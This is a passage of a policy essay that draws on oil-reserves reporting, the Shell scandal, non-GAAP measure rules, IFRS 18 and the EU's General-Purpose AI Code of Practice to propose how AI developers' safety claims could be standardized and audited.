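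These are good reasons for a body that serves capital markets to limit its task, but they don't show that information meant for investors is enough for other people. The ISSB doesn't claim that it is, and describes its disclosures as complementary to reports on a company's effects on society. It lets companies consult GRI's standards and the ESRS when deciding what to disclose about a risk, but not when deciding which risks to report, so companies can't use those standards to add an effect that matters only to outsiders.

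An AI safety standard written only for investors would have the same gap, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion accident for which the developer pays $50 million.

### Would existing standards be enough for AI?

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, thinks companies can report on AI without a new standard. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) explains how to cover AI under the ISSB's standards, the ESRS and GRI's. It uses the four headings these frameworks broadly share: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. For example, it suggests companies explain who on the board oversees AI and what would cause staff to bring a problem to the board.

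None of the three frameworks has a standard on AI, so companies have to report AI as an additional topic when it is material. The ISSB may fill part of the gap, since it is considering changes to six of SASB's technology standards, partly because of AI. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that companies need better guidance on the existing standards instead of another set.

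That position is sensible for a bank or a retailer that uses AI, because such a company already publishes an annual report and a separate AI standard might duplicate much of it. The draft covers effects on society as well as on profits, so it doesn't share the ISSB's narrow focus. But companies would apply whichever definition of materiality their existing rules use, so a company that reports only to investors could still leave out harm to others.

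The draft's recommendations aren't specific enough for frontier model safety. The draft mentions the "safety of AI systems" as something a company might measure, but doesn't define it or specify a test. The two developers that each claimed to stop 99% of harmful requests could both follow the recommendations while counting differently. The draft describes AI metrics as being at an early stage and recommends that companies use their best judgment, which developers already do.

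It also covers the company as a whole. A reader worried about biological weapons needs to know about a particular model and its safeguards, before or soon after the model's release. Developers release new models every few months, so an annual report could be several models out of date. A company-wide summary might also omit a powerful model that the developer used only internally.

Partnership on AI's draft includes a table of who reads which documents. It lists model and system cards as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but only as "relevant" for investors. The draft's recommendations cover financial, sustainability and other company-level reports, and leave the content of model reports to the developers.

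## What do oil reserves teach about reporting estimates?

Before pumping a field, an oil company can only estimate how much oil it holds, based on wells, seismic surveys and experience with similar fields. The company holds most of the data, and outsiders need specialists to judge whether the estimate is reasonable. Much the same is true of an AI developer's claim about what its model could help an attacker do. But American oil companies have reported their reserves under a legal definition since 1978, so there is a long record of how well it has worked.

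### What counts as proved

For three decades, the SEC's Rule 4-10 defined "proved reserves" as the estimated oil and gas that a company could recover from known reservoirs with "reasonable certainty", based on geological and engineering data and on current prices and costs. Oil that was probably there but too expensive to extract did not qualify.

SEC staff explained "reasonable certainty" in 2000 and 2001, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004). As a company learns more about a field, it should be much more likely to raise its estimate than to lower it. In a remote area, the company also needs a market for the oil or gas and a commitment to build the facilities. For estimates based on probabilities, the present rule also requires at least a 90% chance that the company will recover the stated amount or more.

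Suppose engineers estimate a 90% chance of recovering at least 60 million barrels from a field and a 50% chance of recovering at least 100 million. The company might plan its pipeline for 100 million barrels, but it can report only 60 million as proved.

### Congress asks for one method

Congress wanted reliable data on the oil industry after the embargo of 1973. In 1975 it gave the SEC two years to establish common accounting practices for oil and gas producers. The SEC could write the rules itself or rely on FASB's, according to US Code's *Accounting practices* (2020).

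Companies were split about evenly between two methods, which differed mainly in how they treated wells that found no oil. Suppose a company drills five wells for $10 million each and only one finds oil. Under the "successful efforts" method, it deducts the $40 million spent on the dry wells from profit at once. Under "full costing", it records all $50 million as an asset and deducts it from profit gradually as it pumps the oil. Small producers preferred full costing because they feared that successful efforts would make their profits lower and more erratic, and make it harder to raise money for exploration.

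In 1977 GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported that studies had not shown either method to be better in all circumstances. FASB chose successful efforts that December in Statement 19. The board told the SEC that it had considered the possible effects on energy supply and competition, according to a submission preserved by the SEC Historical Society (1978). Small producers protested anyway, with help from members of Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission.

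The SEC overrode FASB in August 1978 with Accounting Series Release No. 253, which allowed either method but concluded that neither gave investors enough information. Both methods record what a company spent, which may bear little relation to the value of what it found. The SEC proposed to develop a third method, reserve recognition accounting, which *Oil & Gas accounting* (Schreider, 1980) explains. A company would record its proved reserves as an asset at their estimated value and count changes in that value as income. If the one successful well had found oil worth $200 million, the company would report a profit of $150 million before selling any of it.

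One critic quoted by the SEC Historical Society called this "a radical, untested and impractical idea". The SEC had planned to introduce the method in stages, but it postponed requiring auditors to check the reserves figures. By 1981 it had abandoned the method for companies' main accounts, largely because the estimates were too uncertain to determine profit.

FASB had already suspended its choice of a single method in 1979. Its Statement 69, issued in November 1982, settled the dispute through disclosure. Companies could keep either method, but they had to publish supplementary figures on their costs, proved reserves and the year's changes in those reserves. They also had to report a "standardized measure" of the reserves' value:

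standardized measure = sum of (net cash flow in year *t* ÷ 1.10^*t*)

A field expected to bring in $100 million a year for three years, after costs and taxes, would therefore have a standardized measure of about $249 million. Every company uses the same 10% discount rate, though it may not suit a particular company. Investors seem to have made limited use of the result. *Market perceptions of reserve disclosures under SFAS No. 69* notes that earlier research found only a weak association between these values and share prices, perhaps because the reserve estimates were unreliable or the valuation method was flawed.

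Congress wanted a uniform method, but companies may still use either of the two methods. The compromise did give readers some figures calculated under common rules, as the ISSB's requirement for electricity emissions later did.

### How Shell overstated its reserves

On January 9, 2004, Shell announced that about 3.9 billion barrels of its proved reserves (counting gas as the amount of oil with the same energy) did not meet the SEC's definition. By May, further reviews had raised the total to 4.47 billion, or 23% of the proved reserves Shell had reported for the end of 2002. The January announcement cut the share price of one of Shell's two parent companies by 7.5% in a day, according to the Financial Services Authority (2004), then the UK's financial regulator.

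Investors paid close attention to the reserves replacement ratio, which compares the reserves a company adds with the oil and gas it produces. A ratio below 100% means its reserves are shrinking. Shell had reported 100% for 1998 to 2002, but the corrected figure was about 80%. For 1999 alone, the correction lowered the ratio from 56% to −5%, because Shell should have removed more reserves that year than it added.

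The SEC traced much of the error to Shell's internal guidelines, which engineers around the world used to decide which reserves counted as proved. Shell settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

| Shell's guidelines | SEC rule and staff guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 1998, raise proved reserves in mature fields to the most likely volume | Data must support reasonable certainty | Over 1.2 billion barrels added by 2001, some without the necessary analysis |
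| No existing market or commitment to build required | Both required in remote areas | More than 550 million barrels recorded in 1997 for Gorgon, an Australian gas field |
| Lenient about government approvals | A clear record that such approvals are routine | Doubtful reserves in four countries, including Kazakhstan and Ireland |
| "Exert caution" in removing reserves | Remove reserves that no longer qualify | Doubtful reserves stayed in the total for years |

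There was a case for the 1998 change. Shell's American competitors also used single best estimates, and a team at Shell had found the company more conservative than its rivals in some respects. But the change accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves Shell added that year, and Shell told the public only that "estimation methods have been refined during 1998". Readers could not tell from this that much of the growth came from a new way of counting.

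Gorgon was a simpler case. When Shell recorded the gas as proved, it had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final decision to invest. It later learned that none of its partners had counted any of Gorgon as proved. By December 2002 its own staff considered the entry "dodgy", but Shell kept it until 2004.

The gas did exist. Shell and its partners approved the project in 2009 and shipped its first gas in 2016. In 2004, Shell expected about 85% of all the reclassified barrels to qualify as proved within ten years. Shell had mostly overstated how certain it was, and safety claims are most likely to go wrong in the same way.

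### Warnings and a part-time auditor

Shell relied on one internal auditor to check reserves across its worldwide operations. He was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, had no staff and reported to the managers whose figures he checked. He visited each operation about once every four years. From January 1999 until September 2003, he rated none of them "unsatisfactory".

The auditor also spent as much effort checking the figures against Shell's guidelines as against the SEC's rule. He later told investigators that managers had objected when he raised conflicts between the two, and that he would probably have lost his job if he had pressed the point. The law firm Davis Polk, which Shell's audit committee had hired, summarizes his account in Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004).

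Shell's managers received repeated warnings. In January 2000, a presentation cast doubt on perhaps 600 million barrels of reserves in Nigeria. The production forecasts supporting them were unrealistic and seemed to have been worked out backward from the reserve figures. Shell stopped adding reserves there but removed none. In February 2002, a note to its top executives identified about 2.3 billion barrels at risk, roughly half the eventual correction, but they removed none of those either.

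Davis Polk described a strategy of delay, in the hope that new discoveries or extended licenses would make the problem immaterial. In November 2003, Walter van de Vijver, who ran exploration and production, wrote to Shell's chairman, Sir Philip Watts, that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. The next month, his staff sent him a memo explaining that Shell had a legal duty to disclose the error. He replied that the memo should be destroyed, but Shell's lawyers made sure it was kept.

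Watts and van de Vijver resigned in March 2004. In August, Shell agreed to pay a $120 million penalty in the United States, and the UK regulator fined it £17 million. The Financial Services Authority (2005) ended its inquiries into individuals without taking action.

### Would outside auditors have caught it?

Oil companies did not have to have their reserves audited. At a congressional hearing in July 2004, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Shell Games* (2004), the accounting professor Bala Dharan pointed out that a company's cash was checked far more than its reserves, and proposed a mandatory audit by independent engineers. Jonathan Duchac, another accounting professor, thought the definition of reserves was less to blame than the way companies applied it, and also favored an independent review.

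In December 2002, Shell's financial auditors at KPMG confirmed that the internal reserves auditor was competent and independent, according to a letter from Watts's lawyers in Mondaq's *Letter from Sir Philiip Watts to the FSA* (2004). The lawyers were defending Watts, who said he had relied on such assurances. But if their account is right, KPMG vouched for the independence of a man who reported to the people he audited. The regulator answered that KPMG's work did not amount to an audit of the reserves.

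A full audit would probably have caught the problem at Gorgon. An accountant with no knowledge of geology could have asked for the sales contract and the decision to invest. The problems in Oman were also visible in ordinary business records. Production there was falling steeply, while the reserves figure assumed it would hold steady until the license expired in 2012. Disputes over how far a reservoir extends are harder to audit, because competent engineers can disagree about the same data.

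The best evidence that outsiders could find such errors comes from early 2004, when Shell reviewed almost 300 fields with the help of Ryder Scott, an engineering consultancy. By April the review had raised the total from 3.9 billion barrels to 4.35 billion, and most of the last additions involved technical data. But Shell had already admitted the problem and wanted to find the rest, whereas an auditor on a routine visit would have had less time and cooperation.

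The criteria an outside auditor applied would have mattered as much as the auditor's independence. Davis Polk thought Gorgon had arguably met Shell's loose guidelines for a brief period, so an auditor checking only against those guidelines might have approved it. Auditors under the White House accord could face the same problem with the AI companies' internal standards.

### The 2008 rules

The SEC rewrote Rule 4-10 at the end of 2008, effective for annual reports covering years that ended on or after December 31, 2009. One change was to the price companies use to judge whether oil is worth extracting. They had used the price on the last day of the year, but now they average the prices on the first day of each of the previous twelve months, as Mondaq's *SEC adopts modernized oil and gas reporting requirements* explains. Averaging might help when prices swing sharply, as they did in 2008,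 when oil fell from above $140 a barrel in July to about $45 at the end of December.

Suppose a field's oil sells for $100 on the first of each month from January to September, $60 on the first of each of the last three months, and $50 on December 31. The average is (9 × $100 + 3 × $60) ÷ 12, or $90. If the field meets every other requirement, its proved reserves depend on which price the company uses:

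| Part of the field | Cost per barrel | Proved at the year-end price of $50 | Proved at the average price of $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wells | $30 | 40 million barrels | 40 million barrels |
| New shallow wells | $45 | 25 million barrels | 25 million barrels |
| New deep wells | $70 | 0 | 35 million barrels |
| **Total** | | **65 million barrels** | **100 million barrels** |

Using an average price keeps a single day of low prices from removing a third of the field from the company's reported reserves. But if the price stays at $50, the company will have reported 35 million barrels that it could extract only at a loss of $20 a barrel. Neither price is a forecast, but the rule makes companies' reserves comparable because they all use the same price.

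The SEC also let companies support their estimates with any "reliable technology", where it had previously favored certain physical tests. When it proposed the change, it asked whether companies would abuse the freedom to choose methods, according to slides from the engineers' society SPEE (2010). The final rule requires that a technology has been tested in the field and gives consistent, repeatable results in the same kind of rock. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement that the technology be widely accepted, which would have excluded proprietary methods. Companies must summarize the technologies behind their estimates for important properties. This approach is a sensible model for AI tests, which also improve too quickly for a standard to list by name.

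Staff guidance on the new rule dealt with the problem at Gorgon. Under that guidance, a company that only intends to develop a field has not adopted a development plan, because adoption requires a final investment decision, according to another set of slides from SPEE.

The SEC still did not require an independent audit, though a company that hires outsiders to estimate or audit its reserves must file their report, according to White & Case (2009). The law firm notes that the SEC drew heavily on Canada's rules. Those rules generally require an independent evaluator or auditor, but the SEC chose not to adopt that requirement.

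Finally, companies may now report probable and possible reserves, which the SEC had generally kept out of their filings. The company in the first example could tell investors about the 100 million barrels it had an even chance of recovering. Because this disclosure is optional, a rival with a similar field may leave it out.

### What this means for capability thresholds

Rule 4-10 was stricter than anything that now governs AI safety claims, and Shell still misapplied it for years. Shell's engineers worked from the company's version of the rule, and its managers had reasons not to correct the differences. Reserves counted toward staff performance scores, a practice Davis Polk recommended ending. An AI developer's staff could similarly work from the company's safety framework instead of a public standard, and the company might leave the differences uncorrected because a result below the threshold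 lets it release its model on time.

An AI board's standard could guard against some of this by requiring developers to explain where their internal definitions differ from the common ones and to withdraw a claim when new evidence undermines it. It could also require a developer that changes its test to report how much of any improvement came from the change, which Shell failed to do in 1998.

The board should not copy the 90% rule directly, because it could let developers withhold bad news. Requiring strong evidence for proved reserves keeps oil companies from exaggerating good news, but a developer that had to be 90% certain before reporting a dangerous capability could stay silent about a model that was probably dangerous.

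The earlier trial with novices, which measured a rise of two percentage points against a threshold of ten, shows the difference. If sampling error is the only source of uncertainty, the results support roughly these statements:

| Chance that the true effect is at least this large | Change in the share of novices who succeed |
|---|---|
| 90%, as for proved reserves | −6 points |
| 50%, as for proved and probable reserves together | +2 points |
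| 10%, as for all three categories together | +10 points |

Under a rule modeled on proved reserves, the developer would report no increase in risk. But the bottom row shows about a one in ten chance that the model has reached the threshold, and a government deciding whether to restrict the model would want to know that. A standard could require all three figures, so that a developer couldn't report only the most flattering one.

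These percentages would still not account for the possibility that the exercise poorly imitated a real attack. Oil companies eventually learn how accurate their estimates were by pumping the oil. A developer may never be able to check its estimate of a rare catastrophe this way, so it has more reason to explain the assumptions behind the numbers.

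## How are measures that companies define themselves regulated?

An oil company that reports proved reserves has to use the SEC's definition. Companies also publish many figures that they define themselves. The best known is "adjusted earnings", which a company calculates by taking its net income under GAAP and removing items that its managers consider unrepresentative. Accountants call such figures non-GAAP measures.

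There is a reasonable argument for letting companies define their own measures. If a retailer pays $12 million to settle a lawsuit this year, its net income may be a poor guide to what it will earn next year. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024), an analysis of a new accounting standard's likely effects, reports that investors find these measures useful for judging performance and forecasting. The same investors complained that they often couldn't tell how companies had calculated them.

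### Three adjusted profits from one set of accounts

Suppose the retailer reports net income of $40 million. Besides the lawsuit, the year included a $20 million cost for closing stores and a $16 million gain from selling a warehouse. The tax rate is 25%. A reconciliation starts with GAAP net income and lists every change the company made to reach its own figure.

| $ million | Removing charges only | Removing charges and the gain | Treating store closures as a normal cost |
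|---|---|---|---|
| **Net income under GAAP** | **40** | **40** | **40** |
| Store closures | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Lawsuit | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Gain on the warehouse | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| Tax on these items | −8 | −4 | +1 |
| **Adjusted earnings** | **64** | **52** | **37** |

The first column removes one-time losses but keeps one-time gains. The second treats both alike. The third would be right if the retailer closes a few stores every year, because closures are then an ordinary cost of running the chain. In that case, the company's underlying profit was lower than its net income. A reader who saw only "adjusted earnings of $64 million" could not work out either of the other figures.

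### The rules of 2003

The SEC had worried about these measures for some thirty years before Congress told it to write rules for them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) contains two sets of rules.

Regulation G applies whenever a public company releases material information that includes a non-GAAP measure, even in a speech. The company must also present the most directly comparable GAAP measure and reconcile the two. The reconciliation must be in numbers for past results, but for forecasts the company has to supply only the numbers it can get without unreasonable effort. The regulation also forbids publishing a non-GAAP measure that is misleading in context.

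Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of filings, is stricter. In a filing, a company must give the GAAP measure equal or greater prominence and explain why its own measure is useful to investors. It can't put its own measure in the GAAP financial statements or their notes, or give it a name that readers could confuse with a GAAP term. It also can't remove a cost as "non-recurring" if a similar one arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two.

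Neither rule covers numbers of employees, subscribers or units sold. These have no GAAP counterpart, so there is nothing to reconcile them to.

The SEC also made some concessions after companies commented. It dropped a proposed ban on adjusted earnings per share. It let companies keep using EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) as a sign of how much cash they had, even though EBITDA breaks a rule the SEC applied to other such measures, because it was already widely used.

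### What disclosure can't cure

The SEC's staff have since published their interpretation of the rules in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), last revised in December 2022. It covers each problem in the retailer's table. A measure that removes one-time charges but keeps one-time gains could be misleading. So could one that removes normal, recurring cash expenses, and the staff treat an expense as recurring even if it comes at irregular intervals. A company that starts removing a type of cost it used to leave in must disclose and explain the change, and may have to recalculate the measure for earlier years.

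This guidance partly closes a loophole in the two-year test, which restricts only how a company labels a cost. A retailer that closes stores every year can't describe the closure costs as non-recurring, but it could try to exclude them under another label. The staff can then object that they are normal operating expenses.

The staff also object to measures that replace one of FASB's accounting rules with the company's own. For example, if the software company with the three-year subscription published an "adjusted revenue" that counted the whole $3 million when it sent the bill, the staff might consider the figure misleading.

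According to examples from the SEC staff, a company gives its own measure too much prominence if it puts the measure first, prints it in bolder type, or describes it as "record performance" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result.

SEC staff consider some measures so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not make them acceptable. The SEC took a similar view of disclosure in footnotes in 1938. A standard-setter for AI safety claims would also need a way to reject some measures even when they are fully disclosed, since a developer could accurately describe a worthless test.

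### The data center that had to move anyway

DXC Technology, an IT services company formed by a merger in 2017, published profit figures that excluded the costs of mergers and similar transactions. In March 2023, the SEC (2023) charged it with negligently classifying tens of millions of dollars in other expenses as such costs. DXC paid an $8 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

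Mondaq's *SEC Charges DXC with Misleading Non-GAAP Disclosures* describes how DXC excluded more than $38 million of costs from its non-GAAP measures over six quarters. DXC had spent the money on closing a data center and moving the work to another, but described it as the cost of combining two merged companies' facilities. The landlord had given notice before the merger, so the business would have had to move anyway.

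According to the SEC, such errors inflated DXC's adjusted net income in three quarters. The overstatements were at least $29 million out of $573 million, $30 million out of $589 million and $24 million out of $472 million, or about 5% each time.

DXC's staff drafted a policy on non-GAAP measures, but the company never adopted it. Some of its financial planners thought the controller's group was responsible for checking the costs, while some in that group thought the planners had already checked them. An assistant controller kept asking for evidence, and once acknowledged bringing it up every quarter.

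The case shows that a reconciliation can't establish whether an adjustment is labeled correctly. It gives the adjustment's size and label, and the arithmetic works even if the label is false, so someone has to check the label against the invoices.

### Measures with nothing to reconcile to

In 2020 the SEC published guidance on the figures that Regulation G does not cover (Federal Register, 2020). The guidance applies to metrics in the part of a company's report where managers discuss its results. Its examples include sales per square foot, monthly active users, employee turnover, energy consumption and the number of data breaches.

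The SEC generally expects a company to accompany such a metric with:

- a clear definition and the method of calculation;
- the reasons the metric is useful to investors;
- an account of how managers use it to run the business.

The company should also consider whether readers need to know about the estimates and assumptions behind the number. If it changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how much the change affected current and earlier figures. If the change is large enough, the company may have to recalculate the earlier figures. The SEC also reminds companies that they need effective internal controls over how they produce their disclosures.

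Shell's brief announcement of its new estimation methods in 1998 would fall well short of this.

The guidance is weaker than Regulation G in two ways. Much of it tells companies what to consider rather than what to do. It also lets each company choose its own definition, so one social network can count anyone who opens its app as an active user while another counts only people who log in.

### IFRS 18 brings the measures into the accounts

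The IASB has gone further with IFRS 18, which it issued in April 2024 and which companies must apply from January 1, 2027. The standard defines operating profit, which the IASB's rules had never done. The IFRS Foundation sampled 100 large listed companies and found that 61 reported operating profit or a similarly named measure, using at least nine definitions. The IASB added the project to its research agenda in July 2014, so a common definition will have taken twelve and a half years to reach companies' accounts.

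IFRS 18 regulates what it calls management-defined performance measures. These are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its financial statements to convey management's view of the whole company's performance, and that the IASB's standards don't already specify. "Adjusted operating profit" would qualify, but free cash flow, return on equity and customer numbers would not. Nor would a figure that a company uses only in speeches or on social media.

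The company must explain in a single note what each measure conveys and how it calculates the measure. The note must reconcile each measure to the nearest subtotal in the standards and give the tax effect of each adjustment. If the company changes the calculation, it must explain why and normally restate the previous year's figures.

The IFRS Foundation's *Illustrative Examples on IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* includes such a note for an imaginary manufacturer. The company adjusts its operating profit from 57,000 to 65,100 by adding back 6,100 for assets that lost value and 3,800 for restructuring, and subtracting 1,800 of gains on property. The year before, it also added back 3,500 of legal costs. It generally classes the costs of patent disputes, regulatory violations and employees' claims as "non-recurring", on the grounds that it has measures in place to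 prevent them.

That is a generous reason, and the SEC's staff might well reject it, but the note at least lets a skeptical investor undo the adjustment, which lowers the earlier year's figure from 56,800 to 53,300.

The SEC keeps company-defined measures out of the financial statements so that readers don't mistake them for GAAP measures, while the IASB wants them in the notes to those statements, where auditors in many countries will have to check them. Foreign companies that file in the United States can comply with both rules because the SEC makes an exception for measures that a company's own standard-setter requires or expressly permits.

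A weakness of the IASB's approach is that a company may announce an adjusted profit weeks before it publishes the accounts that explain it. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has separate guidelines that generally call for the explanation when the company announces the figure. ESMA's *Interaction of the APM Guidelines with IFRS 18* (2026) confirms that these guidelines will continue to apply. The guidelines also cover measures that IFRS 18 leaves out, such as net debt, and forbid companies to display their own measures more prominently than official ones. An AI developer's claims attract the most attention on the day it releases a model, so ESMA's timing would suit these claims better than that of an annual note.

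### How much do companies explain?

The IASB examined the 2021 and 2022 reports of 100 companies from 26 jurisdictions. Excluding operating profit, EBITDA and similar subtotals, 59% of the companies' own measures appeared only outside the financial statements. Companies gave no reconciliation for 14%, a reconciliation with little or no information about tax for 79%, and the detail that IFRS 18 will require for only 7%.

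More than half the companies were European, and the EU's guidelines already called for reconciliations. The guidelines may explain why 86% of the measures had one, but many companies might have provided them anyway. The sample covers only one point in time and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the guidelines were the reason or whether reconciled figures misled fewer people. Investors who read the reports did tell the IASB that the quality of disclosure depended on whether a country regulated these measures and how strictly it enforced the rules, which is useful evidence but not a measurement.

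A reconciliation's usefulness also depends on the quality of the official figure. Gordon, Henry and colleagues (2017), whose research the IFRS Foundation cites, studied 798 companies in 13 European countries. They found that 76% included the interest they paid in cash flow from operations, while the rest put it elsewhere, as the rules then allowed. Two companies could therefore reconcile their own cash measures correctly to official figures that were not comparable with each other. The IASB's new standard, IFRS 18, will remove most of these choices when it takes effect.

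### Reconciling a safeguard claim

An AI standard-setter could let developers keep their own measures but require them to show how they get from a common measure to their own. Suppose a board defines a standard test in which each simulated attacker makes up to ten attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and any useful answer counts as a success. A developer runs the test with 1,000 attackers and 120 succeed, so its safeguards stop 88% of attackers. The developer would rather announce 99%, the figure in the earlier example, and can get from 88% to 99% in three steps.

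| | Attackers stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard measure: ten attempts** | **880** | **88.0%** |
| Add attackers who failed at first and succeeded later | +80 | +8.0 points |
| Add attackers who got only a partial answer on the first attempt | +20 | +2.0 points |
| Add attackers who got a full answer on the first attempt through a weakness the developer has since fixed | +10 | +1.0 point |
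| **Developer's own measure** | **990** | **99.0%** |

The first step changes what is being measured, and a single-attempt figure may be a fair guide to how the model handles casual misuse. Whether the second step is justified depends on how useful the partial answers were, which a biologist might have to judge. The third resembles the manufacturer's treatment of its legal costs as "non-recurring". The developer did fix that weakness, but attackers will look for others, and if a company has to fix a few after every test, the problem is recurring. A reader who rejects only this step can lower the 99% to 98%.

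The gap looks larger when we count the attackers who get through, which is 10 on the developer's measure and 120 on the standard one. A rule like Item 10(e) would require the developer to present the 88% at least as prominently as the 99%, including in the headline of its announcement.

Producing the table would take more work than in accounting, where the retailer can calculate both profit figures from the same ledger. A developer that stopped each test after one attempt would have no results for the other nine, so it would have to run the standard test.

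The larger obstacle is that no authority has chosen a standard test from the many in developers' model reports. If a law required developers today to reconcile their figures to the most comparable standard measure, each would have to choose that measure itself and would end up reconciling one measure of its own to another.

The 2020 guidance is therefore the closer precedent for now, because it works without a common measure. It would serve as a template rather than a source of legal duties, since it covers what companies tell investors. A developer following it would define its 99% as the share of attackers who fail to get a full answer on their first attempt, not counting weaknesses it has since fixed. The developer would also name the model version and safeguards it tested and explain why it considers the figure informative.

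The rule on changes might be the most valuable part. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 97% under a method that counted partial answers as successful attacks. The new model would also score 97% under that method, because the 20 attackers who got partial answers would count as successful. The apparent two-point improvement comes entirely from the new definition, and readers would learn this only if the developer had to disclose the effect of the change.

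A board could introduce these duties while it was still developing a common test. It should also require developers to keep the result of every attempt, including any they leave out of the published figure. Once the board had chosen a standard measure, developers with suitable records could recalculate at least some of their earlier results.

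## How does the drafting of the EU's AI code compare?

The European Union requires frontier developers to document and report their risks, though nobody has yet agreed on a common test. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers should assess severe risks and what they should tell the regulator. A group of experts wrote the code in about nine months and published drafts for comment, so it is AI safety's closest equivalent to an accounting standard.

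The code's legal basis is the AI Act of 2024. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The act covers these duties in a few lines, and Article 56 leaves the details to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, helps to draw up the codes.

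Companies must obey the act, but signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance by adhering to the code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission also focuses its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The code still has a weaker status than FASB's standards, which an American listed company must follow to satisfy the SEC. Adherence to the code also isn't conclusive proof that a company has complied with the act.

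### What developers report

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes the paperwork.

| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | When the developer tests, which levels of risk it accepts, who is responsible | Within five business days of the developer's confirming it |
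| Model Report | Risks, tests, safeguards and outside evaluations | Before release |
| Serious incident report | What happened and how the developer responded | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Detailed records | The evidence behind the other documents | On request, for at least ten years |

Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk.

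The chapter standardizes the contents of these documents far more than the measurements in them. Each developer defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable, include at least one that none of its models has reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. OpenAI could therefore keep its "Critical" level and Google DeepMind its "critical capability level". The two developers that each claimed to stop 99% of harmful requests could probably both comply. The AI Office could find out how each had counted, but readers of a public summary might not.

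The code is more precise than American law on some points. California's law does not define "substantially modified", while the EU code requires a developer to repeat its full assessment when its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. The developer that loosened its biology filter in the earlier example would probably have to assess the model again, because the filter was one of those reasons.

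### Three drafts in nine months

Nearly a thousand people registered for the opening session on September 30, 2024. The Commission had appointed 13 outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, to chair four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with assessing risks, reducing them by technical means and governing them within a company. Their work became the safety chapter. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports more than 1,000 contributors.

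The chairs wrote the text, and participants commented on it in writing and at online meetings.

| Draft | Published | Comments closed | Time for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 14, 2024 | November 28, 2024 | 14 days |
| Second | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 27 days |
| Third | March 11, 2025 | March 30, 2025 | 19 days |

The three comment periods add up to 60 days, half of what the IASB normally allows for a single exposure draft, and the second ran over Christmas. The drafters missed the act's deadline of May 2, 2025. They published the final text on July 10, a little over three months after the last comments closed, without showing the public a fourth draft.

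The AI Act suggests that codes include key performance indicators where appropriate, and the second draft of the code had some. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them, said not to expect them in the final version, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The indicators would have measured how well companies kept their commitments, and would not necessarily have made test results comparable. But removing them left even more of the measurement to developers.

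### Who should test a model before release?

Outside testing was one of the most disputed parts of the safety chapter. The act mentions independent testing in its preamble but doesn't require it. The code's first draft went further. According to The Decoder, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and other evaluators.

Trade groups for technology companies objected to mandatory outside assessment because lawmakers had not put that duty in the AI Act. Civil society groups and safety researchers wanted to keep it because developers have an incentive to rate their own models favorably. The third draft kept the requirement for outside assessment before release but exempted models that a developer could show were safe enough without it.

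The final code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The first exception shouldn't help a developer whose model is more capable than any before it, because there would be no comparable model to point to. The second is easier to abuse, because a developer could look for evaluators late or offer unattractive terms. Under the code, however, developers are expected to search early and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

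The duty also became more specific. Evaluators must have relevant expertise, and developers must give them adequate access, which can include access to the model's written reasoning and to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

The result looks like a compromise, in which companies got exceptions and supporters of outside testing got better access for the evaluators. Outsiders can't trace either change to the comments that led to it, because the AI Office did not publish the comments on the drafts and the chairs did not publish a full account of why they accepted or rejected them. By contrast, when the IASB changes a proposal, it publishes its reasons, usually describing the main objections and its answer to each.

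### The two procedures side by side

| | IASB | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board members appointed by the foundation's trustees | Chairs appointed by the Commission wrote the text; the Commission and member states' representatives judged it adequate |
| Vote on the text | Eight or nine votes, depending on the board's size | None |
| Comments | Published | Summary of an opening consultation only |
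| Reasons | Published with each standard | Brief explanations in the drafts |
| Time for comment | Normally 120 days for each exposure draft | 14, 27 and 19 days |
| Dissent | Members who vote against must publish their reasons | No formal procedure |
| Interpretation | A committee, normally after public comment | The AI Office, with a taskforce of signatories; courts have the last word on the act |
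| Review | Normally begins within five years of the effective date | At least every two years |
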